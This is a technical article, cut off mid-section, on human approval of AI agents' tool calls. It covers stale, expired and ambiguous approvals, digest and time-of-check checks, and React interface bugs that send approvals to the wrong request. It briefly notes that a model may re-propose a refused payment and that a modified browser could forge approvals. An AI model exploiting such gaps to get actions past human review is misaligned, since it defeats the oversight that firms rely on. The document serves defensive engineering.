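# Human Approval of AI Tool Calls: Stale Requests, Unclear Input and Interface State

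## How a person approves an AI agent's action

Human approval of tool calls is a safety control in AI agent software. An agent here is a language model with access to tools (functions that, for example, search a database, delete a file or move money). When the model proposes to use a tool that the developer has marked as sensitive, the software pauses the action and asks a person to allow or refuse it. Developers often call this "human in the loop". Coding assistants use it before running terminal commands, and toolkits for chat applications offer it for payments, deletions and outgoing messages.

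The person usually sees a question and two buttons. Several programs pass the request along, each with its own version of it, and the person may take days to answer. If those versions no longer match, an approval can go wrong even if the person's judgement was sound.

### One payment, from proposal to receipt

Suppose a small firm uses an assistant to pay its bills. The bookkeeper types an instruction to pay Ada for a translation, and the assistant proposes to send her 200 euros. This process involves the model, the server (the developer's own program, which can connect to the bank), the browser and the bookkeeper.

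Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in *How tool use works* that the model never runs anything itself. It emits a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, and other code carries out the operation. This request is a *tool call*. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes its three parts: a unique identifier, the name of the tool and the input. For the payment of 200 euros to Ada, these might be "call 17", "transfer", and the arguments 200, euros and Ada.

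The arguments arrive in pieces because a model generates its output gradually and chat software can forward each piece immediately. MUI, which makes interface components, describes the sequence in *Tool calling*. One message opens the call, further messages add fragments of the arguments, and another marks the input as complete. A fragment may end anywhere, so a screen that displays the amount as it arrives might briefly show 20 before 200. In the open-source AI chat library documented in TanStack's *Tool Architecture*, the wait for approval starts only after all the arguments have arrived.

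Next, the server compares the call with the developer's rules. A rule can be a simple flag on the tool, or it can depend on the arguments. *Tool Approvals*, from a similar toolkit called AI SDK, includes a sample rule that refuses payments by anyone but an administrator, asks a person about amounts above 1,000 and allows smaller ones. Under that rule, nobody would be asked about Ada's 200 euros. In this example, however, the firm's developer requires approval for every transfer, so the server creates an *approval request*, the record that a tool call is waiting for a person's decision, and does not contact the bank.

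The agent now stops working. A *run* is the agent's work from an input to a result or a pause. An *interrupt* is a pause in which the agent asks for outside input before it continues. AG-UI, a protocol for messages between agents and user interfaces, uses both terms. In TanStack's *Overview*, the interrupt ends the run without a final answer, so a single turn for the user consists of two runs with a gap between them.

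While the action is waiting for approval, the browser displays the request. TanStack's sample code shows the amount and recipient in a short sentence, with Approve and Reject buttons. The bookkeeper reads the sentence and clicks Approve.

In AI SDK's sample code, clicking the approval button records only the identifier of the approval request and the value "true". The response doesn't include the amount or the recipient, so what the person authorises depends on the call that the server finds under that identifier. In AI SDK's *Chatbot Tool Usage*, the browser sends the decision only when the application sends the next message or has automatic submission switched on.

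The *resume* is the message that carries the decision back and starts the second run. The server finds the waiting call, makes the transfer and passes the receipt to the model, which tells the bookkeeper that Ada has been paid. Had the bookkeeper refused, the model would have received the refusal instead. It might then propose the same payment again, so AI SDK suggests that developers instruct the model not to retry. An auditor reconstructing what happened has to combine the proposed arguments from the first run with the decision and outcome from the second.

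### Five copies of one request

By the time the bookkeeper reaches for the mouse, the payment exists in five places.

| Copy | What it holds | What brings it up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Model context | The tool call, as part of the conversation | The next request to the model |
| Server record | Call 17, its arguments and its status | The server's own code, or the history that the browser sends |
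| Browser state | An entry in the page's list of open requests | A message from the server, or a reload |
| Pixels on screen | "Send 200 euros to Ada?" | A redraw of the page |
| The person's memory | Ada, translation, 200 | A second look at the screen |

Anthropic describes a loop for client-side tools in which the application resends the conversation every round. The model's context does not change between rounds, so if a colleague cancels a proposed payment on the server, the context still contains an open proposal until a later message reports the cancellation.

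In many systems, the server record is the master copy. The method in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* lets a developer save the paused run to a file or a database, shut the process down and resume the run much later. But TanStack and AI SDK also support servers that store nothing between requests. The browser then sends back the whole message history, and the server rebuilds the waiting payment from it, so the browser holds the master copy. TanStack acknowledges that this mode provides no protection against replay (an old message that arrives a second time) and no authoritative recovery after a fault. AI SDK warns that a modified browser program could fabricate an approval, and offers a cryptographic signature as a defence.

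The browser's state can differ from what is on screen. The page can hold many fields but draw only two, or hold a new value that it has not yet drawn. TanStack's sample question contains no currency or account number because the sample tool has no such arguments. The tool accepts any non-empty text as the recipient, so a later step has to work out which account "Ada" refers to, and the person who approves never sees which one it chose.

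No program can update the bookkeeper's memory, which mixes what the screen showed with what the bookkeeper meant when typing the instruction. Someone who expects 200 may well read 2,000 as 200. A difference between copies matters only when someone decides based on one copy and the server acts on another.

### Stale, expired and ambiguous

A *stale approval* is one where the request or the circumstances changed before the action ran. For example, the bookkeeper correctly approves the payment at 10:00. At 10:01 the firm's owner, unaware of the assistant, pays Ada by hand. At 10:02 the server makes the transfer, so Ada has been paid twice and has 400 euros. The request can also change. If the agent finds a corrected invoice and replaces its proposal with one for 240 euros, the old proposal becomes a *superseded request*, and a late click on it should not move any money.

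An *expired request* is one whose time limit has passed, so it can no longer be approved. In *Human in the loop*, by the cloud hosting company Cloudflare, sample code for an expense approval sets a limit of seven days. The fault occurs when software treats an expired request as live. Suppose the firm gives each payment request one hour. The bookkeeper leaves the page open overnight, the Approve button still works in the morning, and the server pays without checking the time limit. Ada may still be owed the money, and perhaps no harm follows, but the software ignored the firm's deadline. This differs from a stale approval, where something relevant to the payment has changed, whether or not there was a deadline.

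An *ambiguous approval* is input that does not show clearly whether the person consented or to which request. The request itself may still be current. Suppose the bookkeeper answers a request to pay Ada 200 with "yes, but only 20". A poorly designed interface could record the "yes" as an approval and the rest as a comment. In AI SDK, a comment attached to an approval stays on the message as a reason. For a tool that the toolkit itself executes, the comment does not change the tool's input or enter the model's prompt, so Ada would get 200. A plain "ok" is also ambiguous when two payments are waiting, as is a press of the Enter key that the person meant for a different window.

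All three faults differ from a bad decision on a correct and current request. For example, Ada's invoice could be a forgery even though the request is current and the screen shows exactly what the server will do. If the bookkeeper deliberately clicks Approve, the firm loses 200 euros, but the approval worked as designed. To prevent the loss, the firm would have needed better evidence about the invoice or a more suspicious bookkeeper, not software that tracks requests better. The distinction is harder to apply when someone approves out of habit without reading. This is still a bad decision if the person knowingly pressed the right button for the right request, but if they meant the press for something else, they made no decision about the request.

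### One call, a batch, an edit or a standing permission

The bookkeeper's "yes" has so far covered one payment. This is the narrowest kind of approval. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects agents with the programs people use to control them, defines it in *Tool calls* as allowing the operation "only this time". If the command or its target changes afterwards, the agent should ask again.

An agent can also propose several actions at once, such as paying 200 euros to Ada and 50 to Ben, and the interface may collect the answers as a batch. In TanStack's *Multiple Interrupts*, each payment has its own buttons, with an "Approve all" button below the list. The browser keeps individual answers as drafts until every item has one, then sends them together. This is convenient but delays the earlier answers. If the bookkeeper approves Ada's payment and then spends half an hour looking for Ben's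 invoice, Ada's approval is at least half an hour old when the browser sends it.

A batch also needs a reliable way to match answers to requests. LangChain is a framework for building agents. In the default mode of its *Human-in-the-loop*, the application returns decisions in the same order as the proposed calls. If the interface sorts the payments differently and returns the answers in its own order, "approve Ada, refuse Ben" could become "refuse Ada, approve Ben". In a newer mode, each answer carries the identifier of the interrupt it answers. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

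When an agent operates a computer's mouse and keyboard through OpenAI's toolkit, a single pending approval can cover several actions, such as a pointer movement followed by a click, even though it may look like a request for one. The person can judge the series only if the interface lists each action.

Approval with edited arguments would have given the bookkeeper a proper way to say "yes, but only 20". The person changes the amount in a form, and the server runs the changed call. The person has then refused one payment and authorised another, so the software has to replace the old arguments wherever they matter. AG-UI recommends sending an edit as a complete new set of arguments rather than a patch to the old set. A form that sent back only "20" would leave out the recipient.

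The model's context also needs attention because it still contains the proposal for 200 euros. In its newer mode, LangChain by default adds a note to the result so the model can see that a reviewer replaced the call. LangChain still warns that large edits may lead the model to reconsider its approach and perhaps run the tool more than once. In the payment example, the model could then propose sending Ada the missing 180 euros. Some products avoid this problem by not allowing edits. According to VS Code's *Use tools with agents*, the general and terminal confirmations in the code editor's Copilot sessions do not let the user change the parameters. Instead, the user skips the action and tells the agent what to do differently, which produces a new request.

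Standing permission is the broadest form of approval because it covers calls the agent has not yet made. The person chooses something like "always allow", and the agent stops asking. How much this permits depends on what the permission covers and how long it lasts. For terminal commands, VS Code lets the person allow an exact command, every command with a given beginning, or all commands, and each permission can last for a session, for a project or indefinitely. A person who allows a command's beginning may allow more than they realize, because VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* points out that this permission also covers other arguments after that beginning.

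For the payment, "always allow" could mean 200 euros to Ada every month, any amount to Ada, or any amount to anyone. OpenAI's toolkit allows the broadest of these. A developer can record a decision as "always approve", which then covers every call to that tool for the rest of the run. The setting is saved with the run, so it still applies if the developer stores the paused run and resumes it later. A bookkeeper who approved 200 euros to Ada this way would also have approved 5,000 euros to a stranger an hour later, if the same run proposed it.

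For this reason, the option's wording matters more than it does for a single payment. Under Agent Client Protocol, the agent is responsible for the scope and duration of a remembered decision, and the option's name should state the scope. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is stricter. It offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show the user everything the option would allow. Otherwise, the user can approve the action once or write the broader rule by hand.

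## What makes an approval valid, and how it goes out of date

A person approves an action before the server carries it out, so the server has to check just before acting whether the approval still applies. Suppose it is about to send Ada her 200 euros. It has the tool call and a record that someone clicked Approve. By clicking, the bookkeeper meant roughly "this request may move 200 euros to Ada, once, while it is current". The server can check each part of that statement, as well as who gave the approval.

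### Five conditions at execution

The approval has to name the request. If payments to Ada and Ben are both waiting, a bare "yes" could release either one.

An approval also has to cover the exact arguments, because an identifier only points to a record, whose contents may change. In *PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages whose claims a recipient can check, the agent names its own calls, so an approval of "call 17" does not by itself establish what the person approved. The protocol's checker therefore traces the approval to the request it answered, and then to the policy decision that records the tool and its arguments. The claim that a person approved the action fails if the recorded tool or arguments differ from the action's, and counts as unproven if the checker cannot see the arguments.

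The approval must still be in force when the server acts on it. A server that doesn't check this can pay both a request and the one that replaced it, or act on a request that has expired or that the bookkeeper has withdrawn.

An approval is valid only if it hasn't already been used for another payment. A browser on a poor connection may send the same click twice, and a server that doesn't record which approvals have been used would then pay Ada twice. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorisation rules for agents, treats an approval as a permit for one exact call. Dispatching the call uses up the permit, even if the tool then fails. The person then has to approve again, which is inconvenient if the failure was harmless. But an error message doesn't prove that the bank did nothing, because the connection may have dropped after the money left.

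Finally, the approval has to come from someone entitled to give it. Otherwise an intern with access to the page could release 50,000 euros. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol for transactions within and between organisations in which approvers need their own authority for the transaction. Their approval does not raise the agent's standing limits, which still apply to the next payment. *PCM* rejects self-approval and any approver recorded as something other than a person.

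All three works are proposals. They largely agree on what to check, but a developer can't infer from that agreement how many mistaken payments the checks would prevent.

### The click at 8.15 seconds

At 0 s, a bookkeeper's screen shows "Send 200 euros to Ada?" The bookkeeper reads it, glances at the invoice and moves the mouse to Approve. At 8.00 s, the agent replaces the request with one for 2,000 euros to Adam, and at 8.15 s the bookkeeper clicks Approve.

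The bookkeeper had no time to notice the change and stop, so the click expresses consent only to Ada's payment. The outcome depends on what data the click sends and what the server compares it with. In this example, the button sends the data it had when the browser drew it at 0 s. The table shows the result for three server designs, first when the agent creates a new request, number 18, and then when it overwrites the arguments of number 17. The digest "7c1e" is made up and much shorter than a real one.

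| Server design | What the click carries | New request 18 replaces 17 | Request 17 changes in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve whatever is pending | yes | Pays Adam 2,000 | Pays Adam 2,000 |
| Approve by request ID | yes, 17 | Refuses | Pays Adam 2,000 |
| Approve by ID and digest | yes, 17, 7c1e | Refuses | Refuses |

In the simplest design, the server looks up the pending request only after the click arrives. The pending request was Ada's payment at 0 s, but at 8.15 s it is Adam's. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, analysed this kind of flaw in Unix, where a program refers to a file by name more than once and the name comes to refer to a different file in between. The timeline shows that the fault can occur even when an agent has only one open request at a time, so requests need identifiers even then.

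With approval by ID, the server matches the click to request 17, which the agent has superseded, and rejects it, so nobody receives any money. The bookkeeper then gets the request for Adam and can judge it separately. The digest adds no further protection in this case.

A digest is useful when the arguments change under the same ID. A developer might store each request as a row in a database and let the agent edit the arguments there. If the agent changes the payee from Ada to Adam, the server still finds request 17 open and, checking only the ID, pays Adam. If the click also carries the digest of "200 euros, Ada", the server can compare it with a digest of the arguments it is about to use and refuse the payment because they differ.

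The ID is enough without a digest if a single server issues the IDs and no program that can write to the database changes a request after it is created. These conditions are harder to rely on when the agent chooses the IDs, or when the browser holds the master copy of the conversation, as TanStack and AI SDK allow. With a digest, the server can check each time that the request hasn't changed instead of assuming it.

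A digest contains no secret, though, so if the browser supplies both the arguments and the digest, a modified browser can change the arguments and compute a new digest to match. The server therefore needs either its own stored copy of the digest or a signature that the browser cannot forge, which some libraries provide.

An approval can also go out of date after the click arrives but before the server acts. If the click had landed at 7.95 s and the payment had been due to start at 8.05 s, a server that checked only when the click arrived would have paid Ada even though the agent had withdrawn the request in between.

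### What the digest has to cover

Two programs can write the same payment as different text. One might produce `{"amount":200,"to":"Ada"}` and another `{"to":"Ada", "amount":200}`. The order of the fields doesn't change the payment, but the two texts have different digests. If the browser computes its digest from one and the server from the other, the server rejects a valid approval.

*Canonical serialisation* avoids this by giving every program the same rules for writing data as text. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines such rules for JSON, the format in the example. Programs can still exchange the data in its original form, as long as both sides compute the digest from the canonical form. *PCM* uses this scheme to compare approved arguments with those of the action. A server that does everything itself can more simply keep the exact text it created for the request, and use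 that text both to compute the digest and to run the call later.

The developer still has to decide what to include in the digest. If the recipient is only a name, as in TanStack's sample tool, and someone edits the address book after the approval, "Ada" can refer to a different account without changing the digest. The server should therefore look up the account before it asks the bookkeeper for approval, and include the account number in the digest. The digest should also include the tool's name, since a refund of 200 euros to Ada and a transfer of 200 euros to Ada may have identical arguments. In *Agenra*, a permit covers the operation, the typed values and an identifier for each value, and the software takes the arguments from fixed text or from references that cannot change.

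European payment law has a similar rule, called "dynamic linking", in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). Where the rule applies, the payment provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the code that authenticates the payment must be specific to both. Changing either makes the code invalid. A bank that follows this rule would stop the switch from Ada to Adam, but it would not notice that the firm no longer owes Ada anything, because the amount and payee are still the same.

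### Someone else pays the invoice

In the double payment described earlier, the owner paid Ada by hand just before the server did. The approval met all five conditions: it named the right request, covered the right arguments, had not expired, had not been used, and came from the right person. The digest matched because the call had not changed, but the invoice had already been paid.

Adding more fields to the digest doesn't solve this. Suppose the developer includes the invoice's status, which the agent copied as "unpaid" that morning. When the server comes to pay, the copied status still matches the digest, even if the invoice's status has since changed. The server has to look at the invoice again to find out its current status.

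Security researchers call this kind of fault *time-of-check to time-of-use*, or TOCTOU. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as checking a resource's state before using the resource, when that state can change in between and invalidate the check. In one of its examples, a program with administrator rights checks whether the user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to one that the user may not write to. The program then writes to that file, even though its check of the original was correct.

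In that example the gap is tiny, and an attacker has to act within it. Approval can stretch the gap to days, and then even a colleague paying a bill on time can cause harm. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applied the concept to language-model agents, which may read a file or a service's response and act after it has changed. They also measured how often this happens in test tasks. There is still little research on the problem, and the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers in this category.

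If the server checks the invoice again just before it pays, it catches anything that changed while the bookkeeper was deciding. But if the server then takes half a second to contact the bank, the owner can still pay the invoice in that time. MITRE warns that shortening the gap between check and use only makes an attack harder and does not fix the problem.

### Checking again without locking the invoice

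The server could lock the invoice before it asks the bookkeeper and release it after the payment. This would stop anyone else from paying it in the meantime, but that includes the owner, who might have to wait days if the bookkeeper is on holiday.

Database designers face the same choice on a much shorter timescale. In *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, Kung and Robinson (1981) pointed out that locks add overhead even when nobody else needs the data, and proposed doing without them. In their method, a transaction (a group of reads and writes that has to leave the data consistent) first reads what it needs and prepares its changes on private copies. The system then validates the transaction before making the changes public. If validation fails, the system discards the copies and restarts the transaction. Kung and Robinson called this method "optimistic" because it relies on conflicts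 being rare.

To validate a transaction, the system checks whether any transaction that finished after it began wrote something it had read. In the case of Ada's payment, the agent has read invoice 311 and Ada's account details, and the owner's payment has changed invoice 311, so validation fails. The agent starts again, finds that the invoice has been paid and has no reason to propose the payment.

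In the simplest version of the method, Kung and Robinson put validation and writing in a *critical section*, code that only one transaction can run at a time. This closes the half-second gap for data inside the system, because no other transaction can write between the check and the change.

Optimistic checking works best when others rarely change the data. Few people touch a given invoice, so a check that it is unchanged will rarely fail. The firm's bank balance changes with every payment, so requiring it to be the same as at approval would often block harmless transfers. The bookkeeper's decision depended on there being enough money, so the server should check that the balance still covers the 200 euros. A *precondition* is a fact that must be true for the action to go ahead. It can be as strict as "this record has not changed" or as loose as "the balance is at least 200".

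HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use, has a standard way to state a strict precondition. A server can label each version of a resource with an *ETag*. A program that wants to change the resource sends the label back in the If-Match field, and if the version has changed, the server returns error 412, "Precondition Failed". The current specification, RFC 9110 (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), requires a server to evaluate the condition before carrying out the request, but only if the server supports If-Match, as Thomson (2025) confirmed on the HTTP working group's mailing list. A server that doesn't support it can ignore the condition and make the change anyway.

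Jurkovikj (2026), in *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)*, proposes stricter rules, with AI agents in mind. A server that follows them must refuse a protected change that arrives without a condition. The document is a single-author Internet-Draft, not a standard, but its rule about scope fits approvals well. The version label must cover all state whose change could invalidate the intended action, including anything that affects authorisation. A version number on request 17 would not be enough, because the owner's payment changes the invoice but not the request. The rule would also cover a bookkeeper losing the right to make payments between the click and the transfer.

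Jurkovikj also requires the comparison and the change to happen as one indivisible step, with two simultaneous requests never both succeeding against the same old version. The usual tool for this is *compare-and-set*, an operation that writes a new value only if the current value is the expected one. In a database, the last check before Ada's payment could look like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE approvals SET status = 'used'
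  WHERE id = 17 AND status = 'approved'
    AND digest = '7c1e' AND expires_at > now();
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'paying'
  WHERE id = 311 AND status = 'unpaid';
COMMIT;
```

Here "7c1e" is the digest the server has just computed from the arguments it is about to use. Each update changes one row or none. If either changes none, the server undoes both and doesn't contact the bank. If the same click arrives twice, only one of the two requests can match the status "approved". A check of the bookkeeper's authority would go in the same block.

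Checking an approval and marking it as used in separate steps is a known source of faults. GCVE's *CWE-367*, a page in a vulnerability database, includes a July 2026 advisory about one-time login codes in the better-auth package. The software looked up the code and then deleted it, so two requests that arrived together could both use it. A payment approval has the same weakness if it is marked as used only after the payment.

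The database's checks can only use what has been recorded in it. If the owner pays Ada on the bank's own website, invoice 311 stays "unpaid" in the firm's records until someone enters the payment, so the checks would still allow a second payment. The server could first check the bank's record of recent payments to Ada, which would make a double payment less likely but still possible. To prevent it entirely, the bank would have to refuse a second payment for the same invoice. Jurkovikj similarly requires that the rule within a single system apply to background jobs and administrators' tools as well as ordinary requests.

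### Choosing a time limit

An approval needs a time limit mainly because the server can't check every fact behind the decision. For example, the bookkeeper may have approved Ada's payment because the translation looked fine, and a client may complain about the translation on Thursday. The bookkeeper would now refuse the payment, but no field in the database records that. A time limit is a crude substitute for checking such facts, because the older an approval is, the more likely it is that one of them has changed.

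Suppose that relevant changes the server cannot detect occur at a steady average rate λ. The chance of at least one within time t is then 1 − e^(−λt). If there is one such change every 30 days on average, the chance is about 0.14% after an hour, 3.3% after a day and 21% after a week. A firm willing to accept a 1% chance would set the limit at about seven hours. In practice the rate is mostly a guess, and changes may cluster around the day when the firm pays its bills. The acceptable chance also depends on the payment, since 1% may be acceptable for 200 euros to a regular supplier but far too high for 50,000 euros to a new one.

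The time limit on an approval should run from when the information behind it was current. If the agent reads the invoice at 9:00 and the bookkeeper approves the payment at 16:00, the information is already seven hours old, and a limit measured only from the click leaves those hours out. Many systems will need two limits, one for how long the request stays open and one for how long an approval lasts while the action waits to run. Without the second, a payment approved on Friday afternoon could sit in a queue and go out on Monday.

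A limit can also be so short that it keeps running out before anyone answers, and the agent has to ask again and again. Kung and Robinson discuss a similar problem with transactions that repeatedly fail validation. They let such a transaction run again while keeping all others out, which amounts to locking the whole database. For approvals, a milder version would be to reserve invoice 311 for a few minutes while the bookkeeper decides. In their scheme, validation also fails when a transaction has been reading for so long that the system no longer has the older records needed to validate it, even though there may have been no conflict. It makes sense to reject an old approval too when the server can no longer establish whether its preconditions hold.

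### Whose clock decides

The browser can display a countdown, but the server should set the deadline and check whether it has passed. A laptop whose clock is five minutes slow will show four minutes left on a request that expired a minute ago, and users can change their clocks. If there are several servers, their clocks may also differ, so it is safer to use the database's clock for both steps, as `now()` does in the code above.

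*SUDP* (2026) describes a protocol that lets agents use passwords and keys without holding them. A single party, the custodian, issues the evidence that an authorisation is recent, verifies the authorisation and performs the operation, so checking recency does not depend on two parties' clocks agreeing.

Even with one clock, the developer has to decide which event must happen before the deadline. Suppose Ada's request expires at 11:00:00. The bookkeeper clicks at 10:59:59, the click reaches the server a second and a half later, and the payment could start at 11:00:03. The database code enforces the strict rule that the payment must start before the deadline. This will sometimes annoy people who clicked in time, so the interface should show that the request expired and offer a new one.

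Timestamps are also a poor way to match a click to a request. Suppose a server ignores IDs and compares the browser's timestamp with the time when Adam's request replaced Ada's. If the browser's clock runs 0.3 s fast, a click at 7.90 s is stamped 8.20 s, and the server counts it as approval to pay Adam 2,000 euros. If the server uses the request ID sent with the click, "17", it can match the click correctly even when the browser's clock is wrong.

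## How the screen can show or send the wrong request

The server's checks depend on what the browser sends. When the bookkeeper clicks "approve", the browser can send the ID of an open request and the correct digest, on time, and still approve a payment the bookkeeper never meant to make, because the page showed the wrong amount or attached the wrong ID to the button. These faults mostly come from ordinary web development techniques that do little harm in a shopping list or a comment form.

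The examples here use React, a widely used library for building browser interfaces. A React page consists of *components*, functions that each return part of the page. React *renders* a component by calling its function, and calls it again when the data changes. Between renders, React stores the component's *state*, such as the text someone has typed into a box.

### Click handlers from an earlier render

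A click handler is the function that runs when someone presses a button. Each render creates new handlers, and React's *State as a Snapshot* explains that a handler keeps the values from the render that created it. In its example, a form waits five seconds before confirming a message. If someone sends "Hello" to Alice and changes the recipient to Bob during the wait, the confirmation still names Alice.

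An approval button should work the same way. If the bookkeeper presses Approve on Ada's request, the answer should name Ada's request, whatever the agent proposes a moment later. The fault arises when an old handler stays in use after the screen has changed. Suppose a developer adds a keyboard shortcut that approves the request on screen:

```jsx
useEffect(() => {
  const onKey = (event) => {
    if (event.key === "a") approve(request.id);
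  };
  window.addEventListener("keydown", onKey);
  return () => window.removeEventListener("keydown", onKey);
}, []);   // fault: the listener keeps the first request's ID
```

The empty brackets on the last line make React run this code only once, so when the page moves from Ada's request 17 to Ben's request 18, the shortcut still sends 17. If request 17 is closed, the server rejects the approval and the bookkeeper gets a puzzling error. If both requests are open and the page shows them one at a time, the shortcut approves Ada's payment while the bookkeeper is reading Ben's. Replacing `[]` with `[request.id]` fixes this, because React then replaces the listener whenever the ID changes.

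Some developers avoid old values by having the handler look up the newest request when it runs, but this can send the person's answer with a newer request than the one they answered. For example, in version 1.56.5 of CopilotKit, a toolkit for adding agents to web applications, the `resolve` function sends the answer with the newest request the page holds when the function is called. This makes no difference if the button calls `resolve` immediately. But suppose the button first asks for a PIN, and while the bookkeeper is typing it, another run ends with a request to pay Adam. `resolve` would then send the bookkeeper's answer to Ada's request with Adam's request attached. To prevent this, the page should store the request's ID when the bookkeeper presses the button and use that ID in every later step.

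A correct handler can still send an approval the person didn't intend if the page changes just before the click. In the earlier example, the click at 8.15 s came from a button that still held Ada's data. If the page had switched to Adam's request at 8.10 s, the same click would have sent Adam's ID and digest, and the server would have accepted them. The page should never put a new request under a button someone may be about to press. It can leave Ada's card in place, marked as replaced and with its buttons disabled, and show Adam's card below it. Ignoring clicks on a new card for the first half second or so also helps, though the right delay is a matter of judgement.

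### A ticked box or an edited amount that carries over

According to React's *Preserving and Resetting State*, a component keeps its state for as long as React renders the same component in the same place on the page. In one example, someone using a chat program types a message to Alice and then selects Bob. The text stays in the box and could be sent to Bob by mistake.

The following approval card has the same fault. The page shows one request at a time.

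```jsx
function ApprovalCard({ request }) {
  const [amount, setAmount] = useState(request.amount);
  const [checked, setChecked] = useState(false);
  // The card shows the recipient, an amount box, a tick box
  // "I have checked the invoice" and an Approve button, which runs:
  //   approve(request.id, { ...request.args, amount })
}

<ApprovalCard request={current} />                     // fault
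<ApprovalCard key={current.id} request={current} />    // repair
```

The bookkeeper ticks the box for Ada's 200 euros and approves. The page then shows the next request, for 50 euros to Ben. The recipient changes because it comes directly from the request, but the amount doesn't because `useState` uses `request.amount` only when React first creates the card. The bookkeeper now sees "Ben", 200 euros and a box that is already ticked. React's documentation includes a similar fault as an exercise, in which a form for editing contacts keeps showing the previous person's details after the user selects someone else.

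If the bookkeeper clicks Approve, the server receives the ID of an open request and an edit that the form allows, and a digest of the original arguments matches too. The server can't detect that the bookkeeper never changed the 50 to 200, so the fault has to be fixed in the browser. A *key* is a label that React uses to identify a component, instead of relying on its position. With the request's ID as the key, React discards Ada's card and builds a new one for Ben, with 50 euros and an empty tick box. It also replaces the button, so the new card doesn't inherit keyboard focus from the old one.

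If the agent can change a request without giving it a new ID, the key should combine the ID with the digest or a version number. Otherwise, Ada's request could rise from 200 to 240 euros while the box kept the old amount and tick. The card can also show the original amount next to any edited one, so that a bookkeeper who sees "50, changed to 200" can notice that nobody made that edit.

Discarding state too often can instead erase the bookkeeper's changes. React's documentation warns that a component defined inside another one loses its state whenever the outer component renders. *Give list items stable keys*, a short tutorial, gives the same warning about keys made from random numbers. On a chat page that redraws for every fragment of the model's output, this could happen several times a second. If a tick is lost, the bookkeeper only has to tick the box again. But if the bookkeeper has reduced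 Ada's payment from 200 to 20 euros and the amount returns to 200 just before the click, the firm pays 180 euros too much.

Sometimes the page should keep a draft after its card is no longer shown, for example when the bookkeeper looks at Ben's request and then returns to Ada's. React's documentation suggests storing drafts in the parent component or in the browser's local storage, which also keeps them after the page is closed. An approval page should store each draft under the request's ID and digest, and delete it when the request closes.

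### Rows identified by position

The same fault appears in lists. Without keys, React matches rows by their order, and many developers write `key={index}`, which has the same effect. If the first row disappears, the second can take over its text and ticks. Suppose the bookkeeper ticks the box for Ada's request at the top of a list, and a colleague then rejects that request. Ben's request moves to the top and may appear ticked. TanStack's sample code avoids this by using the interrupt's ID as the key.

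In a freeCodeCamp tutorial, Michel points out that wrong keys cause this fault only in components that hold their own state. Moving the state out of the row removes the fault, but for approvals this works only if the developer also stops identifying that state by position. A parent component that stores `drafts[0]` and `drafts[1]` still has the problem, whereas `drafts["17"]` stays with Ada.

A position does more damage when the browser sends it to the server:

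```jsx
onClick={() => approve(index)}        // fault: "approve row 1"
onClick={() => approve(request.id)}   // repair: "approve request 18"
```

Suppose the list of open requests holds 200 euros to Ada, 50 to Ben and 900 to Cleo. A colleague rejects Ada's request, but the bookkeeper's page hasn't updated yet. The bookkeeper clicks Approve next to Ben, and the page sends row 1, which is the second row because rows are numbered from zero. The second open request on the server is now Cleo's, so the firm pays her 900 euros. Correct React keys would not have prevented this, because React displayed the list correctly from the data it had.

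### CopilotKit's default target

CopilotKit's `useInterrupt`, a React hook (a function that adds behaviour to a component), can choose a request by its position in a list. The hook supplies the open interrupts and a `resolve` function for answering them. According to CopilotKit's *Pausing the Agent for Input*, `resolve` takes an answer and, optionally, an interrupt's ID. Without an ID, the answer goes to `interrupts[0]`, the first open interrupt.

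```jsx
resolve({ approved: true })         // answers the first open interrupt
resolve({ approved: true }, i.id)   // answers the one on this card
```

The short form is safe if only one interrupt can be open, the card shows that interrupt, and the button calls `resolve` immediately. CopilotKit's one-card sample meets the last two conditions. It displays `interrupt`, which is defined as the first in the list, so the text and the button refer to the same request.

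With several cards, the short form is right for only one of them. If Ada's request is first and the bookkeeper clicks Approve on Ben's card, the hook records an approval for Ada. No money moves yet, because CopilotKit resumes the run only when every open interrupt has an answer. But once Ben's request has an answer too, the page sends Ada's approval with the other answers, even though the bookkeeper never gave it. The multi-card sample prevents this by passing `i.id` from each card.

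Even if the page shows only one card, that card may not be the first request. A developer might sort requests by amount and display the largest. CopilotKit's *Headless Interrupts* explains that a side panel, a pop-up window or a keyboard shortcut can also answer an interrupt, without any chat on the page. A shortcut that omits the ID answers the first interrupt, whichever card is on screen.

The server can't detect this kind of mistake because the resume contains an ID, which the hook filled in when the code omitted it. According to CopilotKit's *useInterrupt*, the hook's version for Vue, another interface library, logs a warning if the code omits the ID while several interrupts are open. The warning may help a developer who tests with two requests, but the hook still answers the first one.

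The number of open requests depends on the agent, so a page that was safe during testing may not stay safe. The model may propose one payment at a time for months and then two in the same turn. Passing `interrupt.id` even on a single card adds only a few characters of code and removes the dependence on order.

When a request doesn't specify where its answer should go, TanStack doesn't guess. Interrupts from other systems need a *binding*, a record of the run that paused and the generation of the pause. If the binding is missing or malformed, the page may show the interrupt as a status message but gets no controls for answering it. A made-up binding would send the answer to a run that has nothing waiting, and the user would find out only after filling in the form.

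Another option is to show requests one at a time. CopilotKit's release notes for version 1.9.2 describe this change for a different approval function. Several prompts in a row had failed because of how the page drew them, and the new version handles them almost like a queue. A queue avoids confusion between cards, but the bookkeeper can no longer compare the payments side by side.

The text on an approval card matters as much as which request its buttons target. CopilotKit's samples display the agent's message, or "Approve this action?" if there is none. Two cards with that default text look identical even if each button has the right ID. A card for a payment should have an Approve button only if it shows both the amount and the recipient.

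### "Approved" before the server agrees

An *optimistic update* shows the expected result of an action before the server confirms it. "Optimistic" means something different here than in Kung and Robinson's database method. On social media, for example, a "like" appears at once, and the page quietly removes it if the server rejects it.

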